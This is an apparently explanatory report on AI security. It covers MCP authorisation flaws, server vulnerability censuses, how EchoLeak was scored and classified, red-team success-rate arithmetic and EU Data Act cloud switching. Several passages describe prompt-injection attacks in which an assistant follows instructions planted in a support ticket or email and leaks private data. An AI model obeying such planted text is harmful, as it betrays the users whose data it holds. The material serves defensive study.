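According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 revision requires clients to check which authorisation server answered a login, if the answer identifies it, and forbids them from reusing their credentials with a different server. The revision also removed sessions, so servers no longer have to keep track of earlier requests.

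Before the specification's release, the internet company Akamai warned that this change would move some risks to developers. For example, if the client stores the state of a task and sends it back with each request, an attacker might alter that state. Akamai also pointed out that the name of the requested tool now appears in both the header and body of a message. A security filter might approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server runs a different one named in the body. The specification includes an error message for such a mismatch, but the server has to compare the two names to detect it.

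### The confused deputy

When a CV misleads the hiring tool, the tool becomes a confused deputy, because it uses the recruiter's authority on the applicant's behalf. The attacker does not need the recruiter's password, because the calendar service receives a valid request from a program the recruiter approved.

In one form of the problem, a badly written MCP server may accept a token that was meant for another service and forward it there without checking it. The other service then acts on the token, although the recruiter never authorised the MCP server to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) calls this token passthrough and forbids it. Kraishan's scanner flagged it in 98 servers.

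Consent screens can fail in a similar way. Some MCP servers connect users to an outside service under a single identity, and that service may remember that a user has approved the server. An attacker can register a program with the MCP server and send the user a login link. If the outside service skips its consent screen, the attacker's program may receive access that the user never knowingly gave. The MCP server therefore has to show its own consent screen for each new program, and under the guidance, it must not record consent before the user has agreed.

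Token checks cannot stop an attack in which the model is the confused deputy, because the tokens are valid and used by the right program. In June 2025 researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated such an attack against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for support teams. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee asks an AI assistant to process it. The assistant follows the instructions with the employee's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it (Willison, 2025).

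### Why two safe tools can be unsafe together

A tester who separately examined a tool that searches the applicant database and a tool that sends email could reasonably call both safe, because the first cannot send anything to a stranger and the second cannot read the database. But when both are connected to the same model, they supply two of EchoLeak's three conditions, access to private data and a way to send it out. A stranger's CV supplies the third, untrusted content.

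The number of possible routes for a leak grows faster than the number of tools. If a host has four tools that read private data and three that can send data out, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible routes. Another outgoing tool would add four more routes. The suppliers of a database, a calendar and an email service may each have tested their own server, but only the employer knows that it has connected all three.

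Tools that aren't designed for messaging can also leak data. A web search sends the search terms to another company, and a shared document may be visible to people outside the employer. The Atlassian attack put the stolen data in the ticket itself, so a single server provided access to untrusted text, private data and a way to get that data out.

The employer can separate the tools, for example by letting the model that reads CVs use the calendar but not the applicant database. It can also have ordinary code check where data came from before an email goes out, as CaMeL does. Asking the recruiter to approve every tool call helps less than it seems to, because emails to candidates are routine and a recruiter who approves fifty a day may not notice that one contains somebody else's address.

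In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on MCP that supports looking at the whole system. According to Jamison's summary, *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (2026), the agency warned that organisations cannot solve these problems by patching isolated endpoints.

Earlier that month, the NSA and other agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance contains over 100 recommendations, advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and lists excessive permissions among the main risks. An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, published a more detailed list of threats in January. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security*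 (2026) reports that the list contains nearly forty.

### How common the weaknesses are

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) presents the largest collection of public MCP servers. The researchers gathered 368,754 listings from 17 marketplaces, removed duplicates and kept 124,267 servers with available code. Their main aim was to map what the tools do, but they also applied 755 automated security rules to the code of 66,912 tools. Of these, 1.56% triggered at least one alert, usually about unchecked input. The rules covered only the function in which each tool starts, so they could miss faults elsewhere, and some alerts were presumably false.

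Kraishan's census is smaller but more useful for security, because it measured how often the scanner was right. Kraishan downloaded all 21,643 entries in the official registry in August 2026, obtained code for 14,353 servers and scanned it for 31 patterns. A manual check of 294 findings confirmed only 56% of them.

The scanner's accuracy varied so much between types of weakness that Kraishan corrected each rate separately. For example, the scanner flagged 1,373 servers for exposure without authentication, and 30 of the 42 such findings checked by hand were correct. That suggests about 980 genuine cases, or 6.8% of all the servers scanned.

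| Weakness | Servers flagged | Findings confirmed by hand | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure without authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetching unchecked addresses | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Excessive permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
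| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

Correction lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The rates are approximate because one person did all the checking and the sample was small, at 42 findings per type.

Studies of running servers report much higher figures. Zhou and colleagues used search engines for internet-connected devices to find 7,973 remote servers, and 40.55% of them offered their tools without authentication. Kraishan's population also includes programs that run only on a user's computer, which would lower its rate. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

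In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The share open to everyone may be lower, because a server without OAuth can still require an API key. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of the servers in their study used an API key or another fixed token.

OAuth does not guarantee a secure login either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it, and every one had at least one flaw. The 119 servers were about 5% of the OAuth servers they found, and all 119 let new clients register automatically, a feature that caused many of the flaws. The maintainers have since begun to phase that feature out.

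Kraishan also compared versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 41% had changed something while keeping the same identifiers, although in most cases the changes included a rewritten registry description, which the model does not read. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but installed clients receive no warning of them. The registry does not record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether an approved tool's description has changed.

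### The case for one shared protocol

Defenders of MCP can argue that private connectors would be worse. If 20 AI applications each needed a private connector to each of 50 services, developers would have to write and maintain 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they need 20 clients and 50 servers, many of which use the same few libraries. When the maintainers closed a gap that let clients confuse one authorisation server with another, they released updated libraries for four programming languages on the same day as the new specification.

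Shared formats also make it easier for outsiders to look for faults. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that scanned 39,884 server repositories and found 67 servers with previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outside researchers could not do this with private connectors whose code they cannot see. The low number of published faults in private connectors is therefore poor evidence that those connectors are safer.

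Better defaults could prevent many of the weaknesses found in Kraishan's census. New servers would start out protected if the common libraries, by default, accepted connections only from the same computer and required a login. Kraishan also recommends that the registry record tool descriptions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host.

A shared fix still has to reach everyone who uses the software. The maintainers keep outdated features working for at least a year, which gives developers time to adapt but also leaves old designs in use. A mistake in a popular library can spread as widely as a fix. The flaws in all 119 OAuth servers show that developers can also make mistakes implementing a common standard in many separate places.

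The argument for a shared protocol is therefore strongest for logins and message handling, which most implementations have in common. Asana's bug was in its own code, so only Asana could fix it. Each employer also has to decide for itself, whatever changes are made to MCP, whether the model that reads strangers' CVs should be able to search its applicant database and send email.

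## How weaknesses are found, scored and ranked

No organisation can fix every weakness at once, so security teams need a way to find the serious ones and compare them. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let a stranger's email send internal data to an outside server, is a good example because several organisations have publicly classified and scored it, though not all with the same result.

### Threat modelling

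A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, where outside material enters its systems, and who might attack. It is most useful before anyone builds the system, while the design is still easy to change.

The assets of an office assistant such as Copilot include the employees' emails and files, the accuracy of its answers, and the service itself. EchoLeak crossed four trust boundaries:

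| Trust boundary | What could go wrong | Safeguard in published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email enters the mailbox | Anyone can write to an employee | Injection classifier |
| Search results enter the prompt | A stranger's text sits next to private files | None described |
| The answer reaches the browser | It may contain an address that the attacker chose | Link filter |
| The browser contacts other servers | Private data can leave with the request | List of approved domains |

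Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers into seven kinds by what each can reach. EchoLeak needs only an "external-content adversary", someone who controls an email, web page or document that the model may later read. This attacker has no account and never interacts with the model directly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that a real attacker may combine several of these roles.

A threat model of this kind would have drawn attention to the second row, where untrusted text and private files meet, but it would not have revealed which link formats Microsoft's filter missed. Aim Security's researchers found those by probing the product for months.

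### NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

A team that has found a weakness needs to give it a name that others will recognise. Three catalogues are widely used, each meant for a different kind of reader.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives researchers and standards writers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. EchoLeak, for example, is an attack on deployed generative AI that compromises privacy. The attacker must control a resource that the model reads, but doesn't need access to the weights. The attack fits two entries, indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039). Indirect prompt injection is also listed under availability and integrity, because attackers can use planted instructions to compromise those too.

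ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes an attack from beginning to end, which suits teams that rehearse attacks or plan how to detect them. The July 2026 data of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics, the aims an attacker pursues, with specific techniques under them. EchoLeak would run roughly from attack staging (writing and testing the email) through initial access and collection to exfiltration, the theft of the data. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051.

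ATLAS also labels the evidence for each technique (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" if real attackers have used it. EchoLeak alone would support only the "demonstrated" label. The catalogue is growing quickly, with one project alone contributing more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies (MITRE, 2026).

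OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The list is meant for developers who want to know where to start. EchoLeak involves at least three of the risks in the 2026 edition: prompt injection (ranked first), sensitive information disclosure (second) and improper output handling (tenth).

The catalogues differ on what counts as a security problem. OWASP ranks misinformation seventh, although a model can mislead people without any attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy and other failures that occur without an adversary. They also focus on attacks that exploit how models learn from data, so the theft of LiteLLM's publishing tokens falls outside their main subject. That theft fits under credential access in ATLAS and supply chain in OWASP's list. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has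 expanded its mappings to the other two catalogues, which helps a tester who must report one finding to several audiences.

### EchoLeak's CVE number and CVSS score

A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability, so that suppliers, customers and journalists know they mean the same flaw. Microsoft is allowed to assign these numbers to flaws in its own products. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft reserved the number for EchoLeak in April 2025 and published the record on 11 June.

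The number carries no information about severity. For that, most organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgements into a base score from 0 to 10. A vector records the judgements in abbreviated form, such as AV:N for an attack over a network. Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak has these settings, shown with the weight that CVSS 3.1 gives each:

| Judgement | Microsoft's setting | Weight |
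|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality impact | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity impact | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability impact | None | 0 |

"Scope changed" means that the damage extends beyond the component that has the flaw. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the formulas. The three impact weights come first:

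combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

The other four weights measure how easy the attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the result is 9.3, the score Microsoft published. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

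The NVD's analysts gave the same flaw 7.5, which is only "high". They set the scope to unchanged and the integrity impact to none. The formula for an unchanged scope gives 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.48. Microsoft's settings seem to fit the attack better, since the attacker altered Copilot's answer and the stolen files could come from other programs. But the choice of scope depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox count as one system or two, which is debatable.

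Other judgements are just as open to argument. The employee had to ask Copilot a question before anything happened, and a strict assessor might call that user interaction. Recalculating the score with different settings shows how much depends on such choices:

| Change to Microsoft's settings | Base score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 |
| Integrity impact: none | 8.6 |
| Scope: unchanged | 8.2 |
| User interaction: required | 8.2 |
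| Attack complexity: high | 7.5 |
| Scope unchanged and no integrity impact (NVD) | 7.5 |

Microsoft's full vector also records that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. These two factors multiply the base score of 9.3 by 0.91 and 0.95, lowering it to 8.1. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same two scores for another Copilot flaw with an identical vector.

### What the score leaves out

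FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says the base score represents qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. That works well for a missing check in a program, which fails the same way every time, but a language model may follow a planted instruction on one attempt and not on the next. CVSS does not record how often an attack succeeds. The closest metric, attack complexity, has only two values, so an attack that works nine times in ten and one that works one time in fifty must each be assigned one of them. The success rate can also change when the developer updates the model, even if the planted instruction stays the same.

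The damage depends on what the customer has connected to Copilot. A Copilot that can search the board's papers can leak far more than one that can search only public brochures. CVSS lets a company adjust for this through an environmental score. If a company whose Copilot can search only public brochures set the confidentiality impact to none, its score would fall from 9.3 to 5.8. But headlines and most scanning tools show the published score, which is the same for every company.

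CVSS can record that no fix exists, but doing so doesn't change the score. It also has no good way to describe a partial fix. Microsoft closed the routes EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot, so "official fix" is accurate for this CVE. But the model could still follow instructions in an email, which made ReLeak possible.

Some of these complaints are about things a severity score isn't meant to measure. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national incident response team, stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. In November 2026 its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had repaired its servers a year and a half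 earlier, so no vulnerable copy should have been left to attack. A customer deciding what to do would learn more from the "exclusively hosted service" tag on the CVE record, which indicates that only Microsoft could install a fix.

### Scoring systems for AI, and whether assessors agree

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS score and adds ratings for traits of AI agents, such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. These ratings also depend on judgement, so they give assessors more to disagree about.

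People already disagree when they score vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In a 2024 study, Julia Wunder and colleagues asked CVSS users to score common vulnerabilities. When 59 of those users scored the same ones again, 68% gave a different severity rating. No comparable test of AIVSS seems to have been published, so there is little reason yet to trust small differences between its scores.

EchoLeak's severity rating and classification also changed, although the attack itself did not. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates vulnerabilities in words instead of numbers. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a log of changes to the flaw's record, lists CISA's rating of the technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025 and "total", the highest level, by 14 June. Microsoft first classified the flaw as command injection (CWE-77 in a public list of weakness types) and later moved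 it to the broader category of injection (CWE-74).

Until there is better evidence, the reasons behind a score can be more useful to a company than the score itself. An administrator can work out what to restrict from the description "An outsider can make the assistant send any file it can read", but not from a score of 9.3.

### Red teaming and repeated attempts

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. For a language model the result is often a success rate, which is easy to misread. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

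1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attack like EchoLeak gets many chances from a single email, so even a 1% success rate per question can make a leak likely. If Copilot retrieves the email for one question in ten, and the model follows the email's instructions one time in ten, each question has a 1% chance of causing a leak. After 100 questions, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%.

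The formula can also convert a success rate over many attempts into a rate per attempt. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with poisoned agents, the 93% success rate is the rate of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance, that is only about 8% per attempt, so comparing the 93% with another study's single-attempt rate would be misleading.

If all 100 attempts in a test fail, the attack's true success rate could still be 3%, because at that rate 100 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

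Repeated attempts are often not independent. In the Copilot example, all 100 questions involve the same email. If Microsoft's classifier blocks it, every question is safe, and the true risk is lower than 63%. An average can also hide differences between targets. If an attack always works against 1% of companies, because of how they have set up the assistant, and never against the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times against one company chosen at random still gives a 1% chance of success. The defender may also notice the first failed attempts and block the sender.

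When attackers learn from failed attempts, the risk grows faster than a constant success rate would predict. In the Google DeepMind tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of tasks. At a constant success rate, it would have resisted all 320 attempts in about 74% of tasks, but it did so in only 66%. For the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, the predicted and observed figures were both 10%. With only 100 tasks, the difference for Argon could partly be chance, but it is what one would expect if the attacking agents improved with practice.

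A red-team result means little unless readers also know the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and whether the attacker could adapt. Even a thorough test covers only the version and connections that existed at the time, so adding one email tool can make the result out of date.

### Weaknesses without a CVE

A CVE works best for a flaw in particular versions of a product. The mcp-remote flaw and the tampered Trivy release both fit well, because users could check whether they had an affected version.

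Data poisoning rarely fits the system of numbering vulnerabilities. When someone plants a comment on a web page to poison training data, the weakness lies in the practice of training on public text, which no single supplier controls. Nobody may know which models were trained on the comment, and there is no corrected version to install. A backdoor in one published model file could get a vulnerability number, but only after someone found it.

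Data leaks pose a different problem because many are events rather than flaws in a product. The thieves who read the driving licences Uber held used valid credentials, and Uber had no faulty version to replace. Leakage from a trained model varies in degree. Membership inference may identify only a few training documents, and no agreed threshold separates a vulnerability from normal model behaviour. Companies that can repair every copy of their own service also have little practical need for a CVE, though Microsoft published one for EchoLeak.

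### What incident databases miss

Incident databases are meant to record what has gone wrong, and OWASP used them for its ranking for the first time in 2026. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Classifiers could sort 6,639, and the other 14% contained too little detail. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the incident data counted for 25% of the ranking, and practitioners' votes still mattered most.

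Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk for the third edition running, but it would not have made the top ten on incident records alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to test, because someone could use the same argument to defend a high rank for any rarely recorded risk.

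Labels may explain part of the gap. Microsoft's title for EchoLeak is "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and its description includes the phrase "Ai command injection". Field Effect notes that the discoverers called it an "LLM Scope Violation". None of these contains the words "prompt injection", so a classifier could reasonably file EchoLeak under information disclosure. Successful injections are also hard to notice, so some of the resulting thefts may go unreported.

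A vulnerability database also lists flaws that no one has exploited, so some of OWASP's "incidents" were probably discoveries by researchers. Incident counts don't account for how many people use a system or how easily they can notice a problem. Misinformation ranks high on recorded cases, but millions of people use chatbots and can spot a false answer, while few can see a poisoned document. The direct tests of current models are better evidence than the votes or the counts that prompt injection deserves a high rank.

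OWASP's data are more useful where they agree with the votes. Both support ranking sensitive information disclosure second and moving excessive agency up from sixth to third. Excessive agency means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though EchoLeak could not have sent anything out without it. A company whose assistant displays images from the web should therefore not simply address the weaknesses in the order OWASP lists them.

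### The UK assessment of 2024

*Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from the accounting firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, assesses weaknesses across the whole AI life cycle. One team reviewed academic papers, another reviewed government and industry reports, and each checked the other's selection. The researchers also interviewed two experts and five of Grant Thornton's clients. They did not rank the weaknesses because a ranking would have been subjective and they found no literature to base one on.

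The tables list 32 weaknesses across design, development, deployment and maintenance, and describe how an attacker might exploit each. They label a weakness "AI" if it exists only because of AI, "software" if it would exist anyway, and "AI/software" if it belongs to both. Of the 32, 11 are labelled "AI", 6 "software" and 15 "AI/software", so nearly two-thirds are at least partly problems that ordinary security teams already know.

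Some of the labels are unconvincing. The researchers attribute insider threats to AI alone, although employees stole data long before AI. They also place prompt injection in the development phase, whereas Vassilev and colleagues treat it as an attack on deployed systems. Both placements can be useful, since developers create the conditions that attackers later exploit, but a reader who checks only the deployment table will miss prompt injection.

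The assessment includes 23 case studies, some of real attacks and some of demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that there were few suitable real cases and that this limited their conclusions. They also assessed each weakness separately, so their work does not show how several small faults can combine, as they did in EchoLeak.

The assessment informed the government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. The code has 13 principles, including threat modelling and security testing. It also adds a fifth phase for the end of a system's life, when the owner has to dispose of the model and data safely. The European standards organisation ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code in 2025, followed by a European Standard, EN 304 223.

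## The EU Data Act, Articles 23 and 24, and moving an AI service to another cloud

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) is binding law, unlike the UK's code of practice, and has applied since 12 September 2025. Much of it concerns data from connected products such as cars and machines, but one chapter gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. That chapter is mainly about competition, but it matters for AI because many companies train and run their models on rented computers.

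In an invented example, a company repairs industrial pumps, and its engineers put questions to an AI assistant that runs at a cloud provider. The repair company has found a cheaper provider and wants to move:

- the weights of an open-weight model, which it fine-tuned on records of past repairs
- a document index, which holds passages from manuals and repair reports, with embeddings that let the assistant find them
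- the logs, which record the engineers' questions, the assistant's answers and who opened which document

### What Articles 23 and 24 require

Article 23 forbids cloud providers from imposing commercial, technical, contractual or organisational obstacles on customers who want to leave, and requires them to remove any that exist. The repair company must be able to end its contract, sign with a competitor that offers the same type of service, and take its data and digital assets with it. Where technically feasible, it must also be able to separate rented machines from the other services in a bundle, for example to rent machines from the competitor while keeping the old provider's search program.

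Article 24 limits these duties to the source provider's own services, contracts and commercial practices. If the assistant runs slowly on the destination provider's machines, the source provider does not have to fix it. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the duties are limited because a source provider cannot see into the destination provider's systems.

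Security requirements come from two other provisions, not from Articles 23 and 24. Under those articles alone, a source provider could remove every obstacle to leaving and still send the model's weights over an unprotected connection.

Under Article 25(2)(a)(iv), the contract must require the source provider to maintain a high level of security throughout the switch, particularly while the data are in transit and during a later period when the customer can still retrieve them. The Act doesn't define "high", but under a recital the provider should extend the security it promised for the normal service to the connections and devices it is responsible for during the move. A customer that negotiated strong encryption for everyday use can therefore expect it for the transfer too.

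Article 30(6) also protects providers, who do not have to compromise their own security or the customer's to make a switch possible. For example, the source provider could refuse to give a competitor's staff an administrator account. It probably could not use this clause to refuse all export, because Article 23 would still apply and it could offer a safer method.

### Whether a model interface is covered

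The switching rules apply to a "data processing service". Article 2 defines this as a digital service that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources, which they can obtain and release with little effort. Rented machines clearly qualify. A platform on which customers fine-tune and run models probably does too, because the recitals count software and development tools among computing resources.

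It is harder to say whether the definition covers a model interface, which takes a customer's text and returns an answer. The interface runs on the provider's shared processors and its capacity grows with demand, which fits the definition. But the customer buys answers and cannot configure the machines. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act's Switching Framework* raises a similar doubt about project management and customer relations software, which businesses value for what it does and not for access to computing. That objection is stronger for a finished office assistant than for a bare model interface, which provides little except computation. Even so, a company that depends on such an interface cannot be sure that the switching rules protect it.

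Article 31 removes several duties, including the ban on switching charges, if the provider built most of a service's main features for one customer and does not sell the service widely. Fine-tuning by the repair company would not normally trigger this exception, since the provider sells the same hosting to everyone. Temporary test versions are exempt from the whole chapter, so the chapter gives a company that loads real documents into a trial no right to a secure transfer or to erasure.

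### What the company can take with it

Article 2 defines two categories that a customer can move, exportable data and digital assets. Exportable data are the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generated or helped to generate. They exclude any intellectual property or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. Digital assets are things in digital form, such as applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the source provider.

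The definitions do not mention AI models, so some of these classifications are open to argument:

| Item | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded documents and training examples | Exportable data | The company's own input |
| Weights fine-tuned from an open-weight model | Digital asset, perhaps also exportable data | The model's licence does not depend on the cloud contract |
| Weights fine-tuned from the source provider's private model | Probably neither | The original model belongs to the provider |
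| Passages and embeddings in the index | Exportable data | Input, and output computed from it |
| The provider's own search program | Neither | The provider's intellectual property |
| Questions and answers in the logs | Exportable data | Input and output |
| Records of who opened what | Probably exportable data | Metadata from the company's use |
| Document permissions and security settings | Digital asset | A recital lists them |

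The repair company can take its weights because it started from an open-weight model. If it had used LoRA on a private model instead, it could argue that its use of the service had helped to generate the small set of added weights. The provider could object that those weights reveal something about the provider's model. Even if the company won, it would gain little, because the added weights do not work without the model they were trained for.

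The contract must list every category of data and digital assets that the customer can move, and every category that the provider withholds to protect its trade secrets. A customer can therefore check before signing whether fine-tuned weights are among the assets it can move.

The embeddings in the index are only useful with the program that computed them. If the destination provider uses a different one, the company has to compute them again from the passages, so it needs the passages more than the embeddings. It also needs the permissions, because without them any engineer could use the assistant to get information from a document that only managers may open.

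The logs are the item least certain to be exportable. According to a recital, exportable data should exclude information about the security of the provider's service if exporting it would expose the provider to attack. This exclusion makes sense for a list of the provider's internal defences, but it might also cover some of the records that the company would need to investigate a break-in.

### How long two copies exist

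Suppose the repair company gives notice on 1 February 2027 and both sides use the full time allowed:

| Stage | Legal limit | Dates | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | 1 February to 1 April | One |
| Transition | At most 30 days | 1 April to 1 May | Two, once copying starts |
| Retrieval | At least 30 days | 1 May to 31 May | Two |
| Erasure | After retrieval, with no fixed deadline | From 31 May | Two until it is complete |

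Two copies exist for at least 60 days if the company copies everything on the first day of the transition, and for at least 30 days if it waits until the last. Copying can be quick. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about two minutes. The company could therefore set up the new system with made-up documents and move the real ones near the end of the transition.

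The source provider can ask for a longer transition of up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must tell the customer within 14 working days of the switching request and justify the delay. The transition in the example could then last until 1 November and the retrieval period until 1 December, so two copies could exist for 244 days. The customer also has the right to extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.

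The extra time alone adds little risk. If the source provider has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, keeping the old copy for 60 days adds a risk of about 0.16%, and 244 days adds about 0.67%. These figures assume the daily risk of a normal year, but the risk is probably higher during a move because staff create temporary credentials, open new connections and change settings.

### What can go wrong at each step

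During the notice period, the main danger is a false request. The customer tells the source provider where to send its data, so a thief with a stolen administrator account could direct the data to their own account. The provider can prevent this by confirming the request with a known contact through another channel. Customers may also hire another company to manage the move, which gives one more party access to everything.

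The transfer needs a credential that can read all the files. Cursor's loss in the Fireworks breach began with a read-only key to a single storage folder, so the repair company should limit this credential to the files it is moving and cancel it when copying ends. It should also compare hashes of the weights before and after the transfer. This would reveal any change made in transit, but not a backdoor that was already there. Settings files often contain passwords, and issuing new passwords at the destination is safer than copying the old ones.

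If the source provider screened documents for prompt injections, its filter belongs to that provider and does not move with the service. The new provider may have nothing similar. It may also round the model's weights to save computing resources, which can activate a hidden fault. The repair company should therefore repeat its security tests on the new system before its engineers use it, and check that the model server does not accept requests from strangers.

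The old copy of the data is easiest to neglect during the retrieval period. The Act treats the contract as ended once the switch has succeeded, and by then the engineers have stopped using the old system. The source provider must still protect the data, but the repair company may no longer be watching the alerts. The company can reduce the risk by cancelling every old credential except the one it needs for retrieval.

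The Act requires the contract to guarantee full erasure, but sets no deadline and does not require proof. The duty also applies only if the switch succeeded, so a dispute over whether it did could leave the old copy in place. Notion's transcripts were still at Fireworks although Notion said the contract forbade it, so a company has good reason to ask for written confirmation of erasure. If the company holds its own encryption keys, it can also destroy them to make any remaining encrypted copy unreadable.

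Erasing the logs can destroy evidence. Mercor didn't finish investigating its March break-in until June. If the repair company discovered a break-in at its old provider after a similar delay, the records showing what the intruder had opened might be gone. The company should copy all available access records before the retrieval period ends, even if it won't use them in the new system.

### The destination provider

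The security duty in Article 25 binds the source provider. But according to the recitals, the customer and the destination provider are responsible for uploading the data, and some of the most likely mistakes happen during the upload. Article 27 applies to destination providers, but it only requires everyone involved to cooperate in good faith so that the switch works, the data arrive on time and the service continues. The article does not mention security, although a recital on the same duty mentions a "secure and timely transfer".

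If the destination provider left the uploaded index open to the internet, it would not clearly have broken the Act's switching rules, though it might well have broken other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires protection for personal data, such as the engineers' names in the logs, and the NIS 2 Directive sets general cybersecurity duties for cloud providers. But neither law is designed specifically for the weeks when a service is being moved, and the GDPR does not protect non-personal data such as a pump manual.

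It is reasonable not to hold the source provider responsible for systems it can't inspect, but that doesn't explain why the destination provider has no matching duty for its own side of the transfer. Before it uploads anything, the repair company should fill this gap in its new contract by specifying how the destination provider will protect uploaded files from the first day.

### Does portability weaken security?

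Easier switching creates security risks. Each move creates another copy of the data and more credentials. Providers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces to customers and the destination providers concerned, and attackers can try to misuse any interface, as with the Model Context Protocol. Article 35 addresses this concern by requiring that standards for moving between services not harm security.

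Depending on one provider is also dangerous. The recitals describe switching as a way to make customers more resilient, and Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a push in November to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. The Fireworks breach shows why customers need to be able to leave a provider. Uber and Notion disconnected within a day of their first warning, but a company that ran its whole service at Fireworks might have hesitated.

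The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of security, confidentiality and availability. Suppose the repair company runs its assistant at two providers permanently, which the Act also supports, and that breaches and outages at one are independent of those at the other. If each provider has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach nearly doubles, to 1.99%. If each is out of service 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, both are out at once for about half a minute a year.

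That calculation is valid only if the two providers are independent, and they may not be, because cloud providers often rent machines from other cloud providers, as Fireworks did. A company that wants protection from outages should ask whose machines its new provider uses.

The case for portability is stronger for a single move than for permanent use of two providers. The security risks of a move are temporary and mostly under the customer's control, and a company that can't leave has little power over a careless provider. Using two providers permanently is worth the extra exposure only if the company fears an outage more than a leak.

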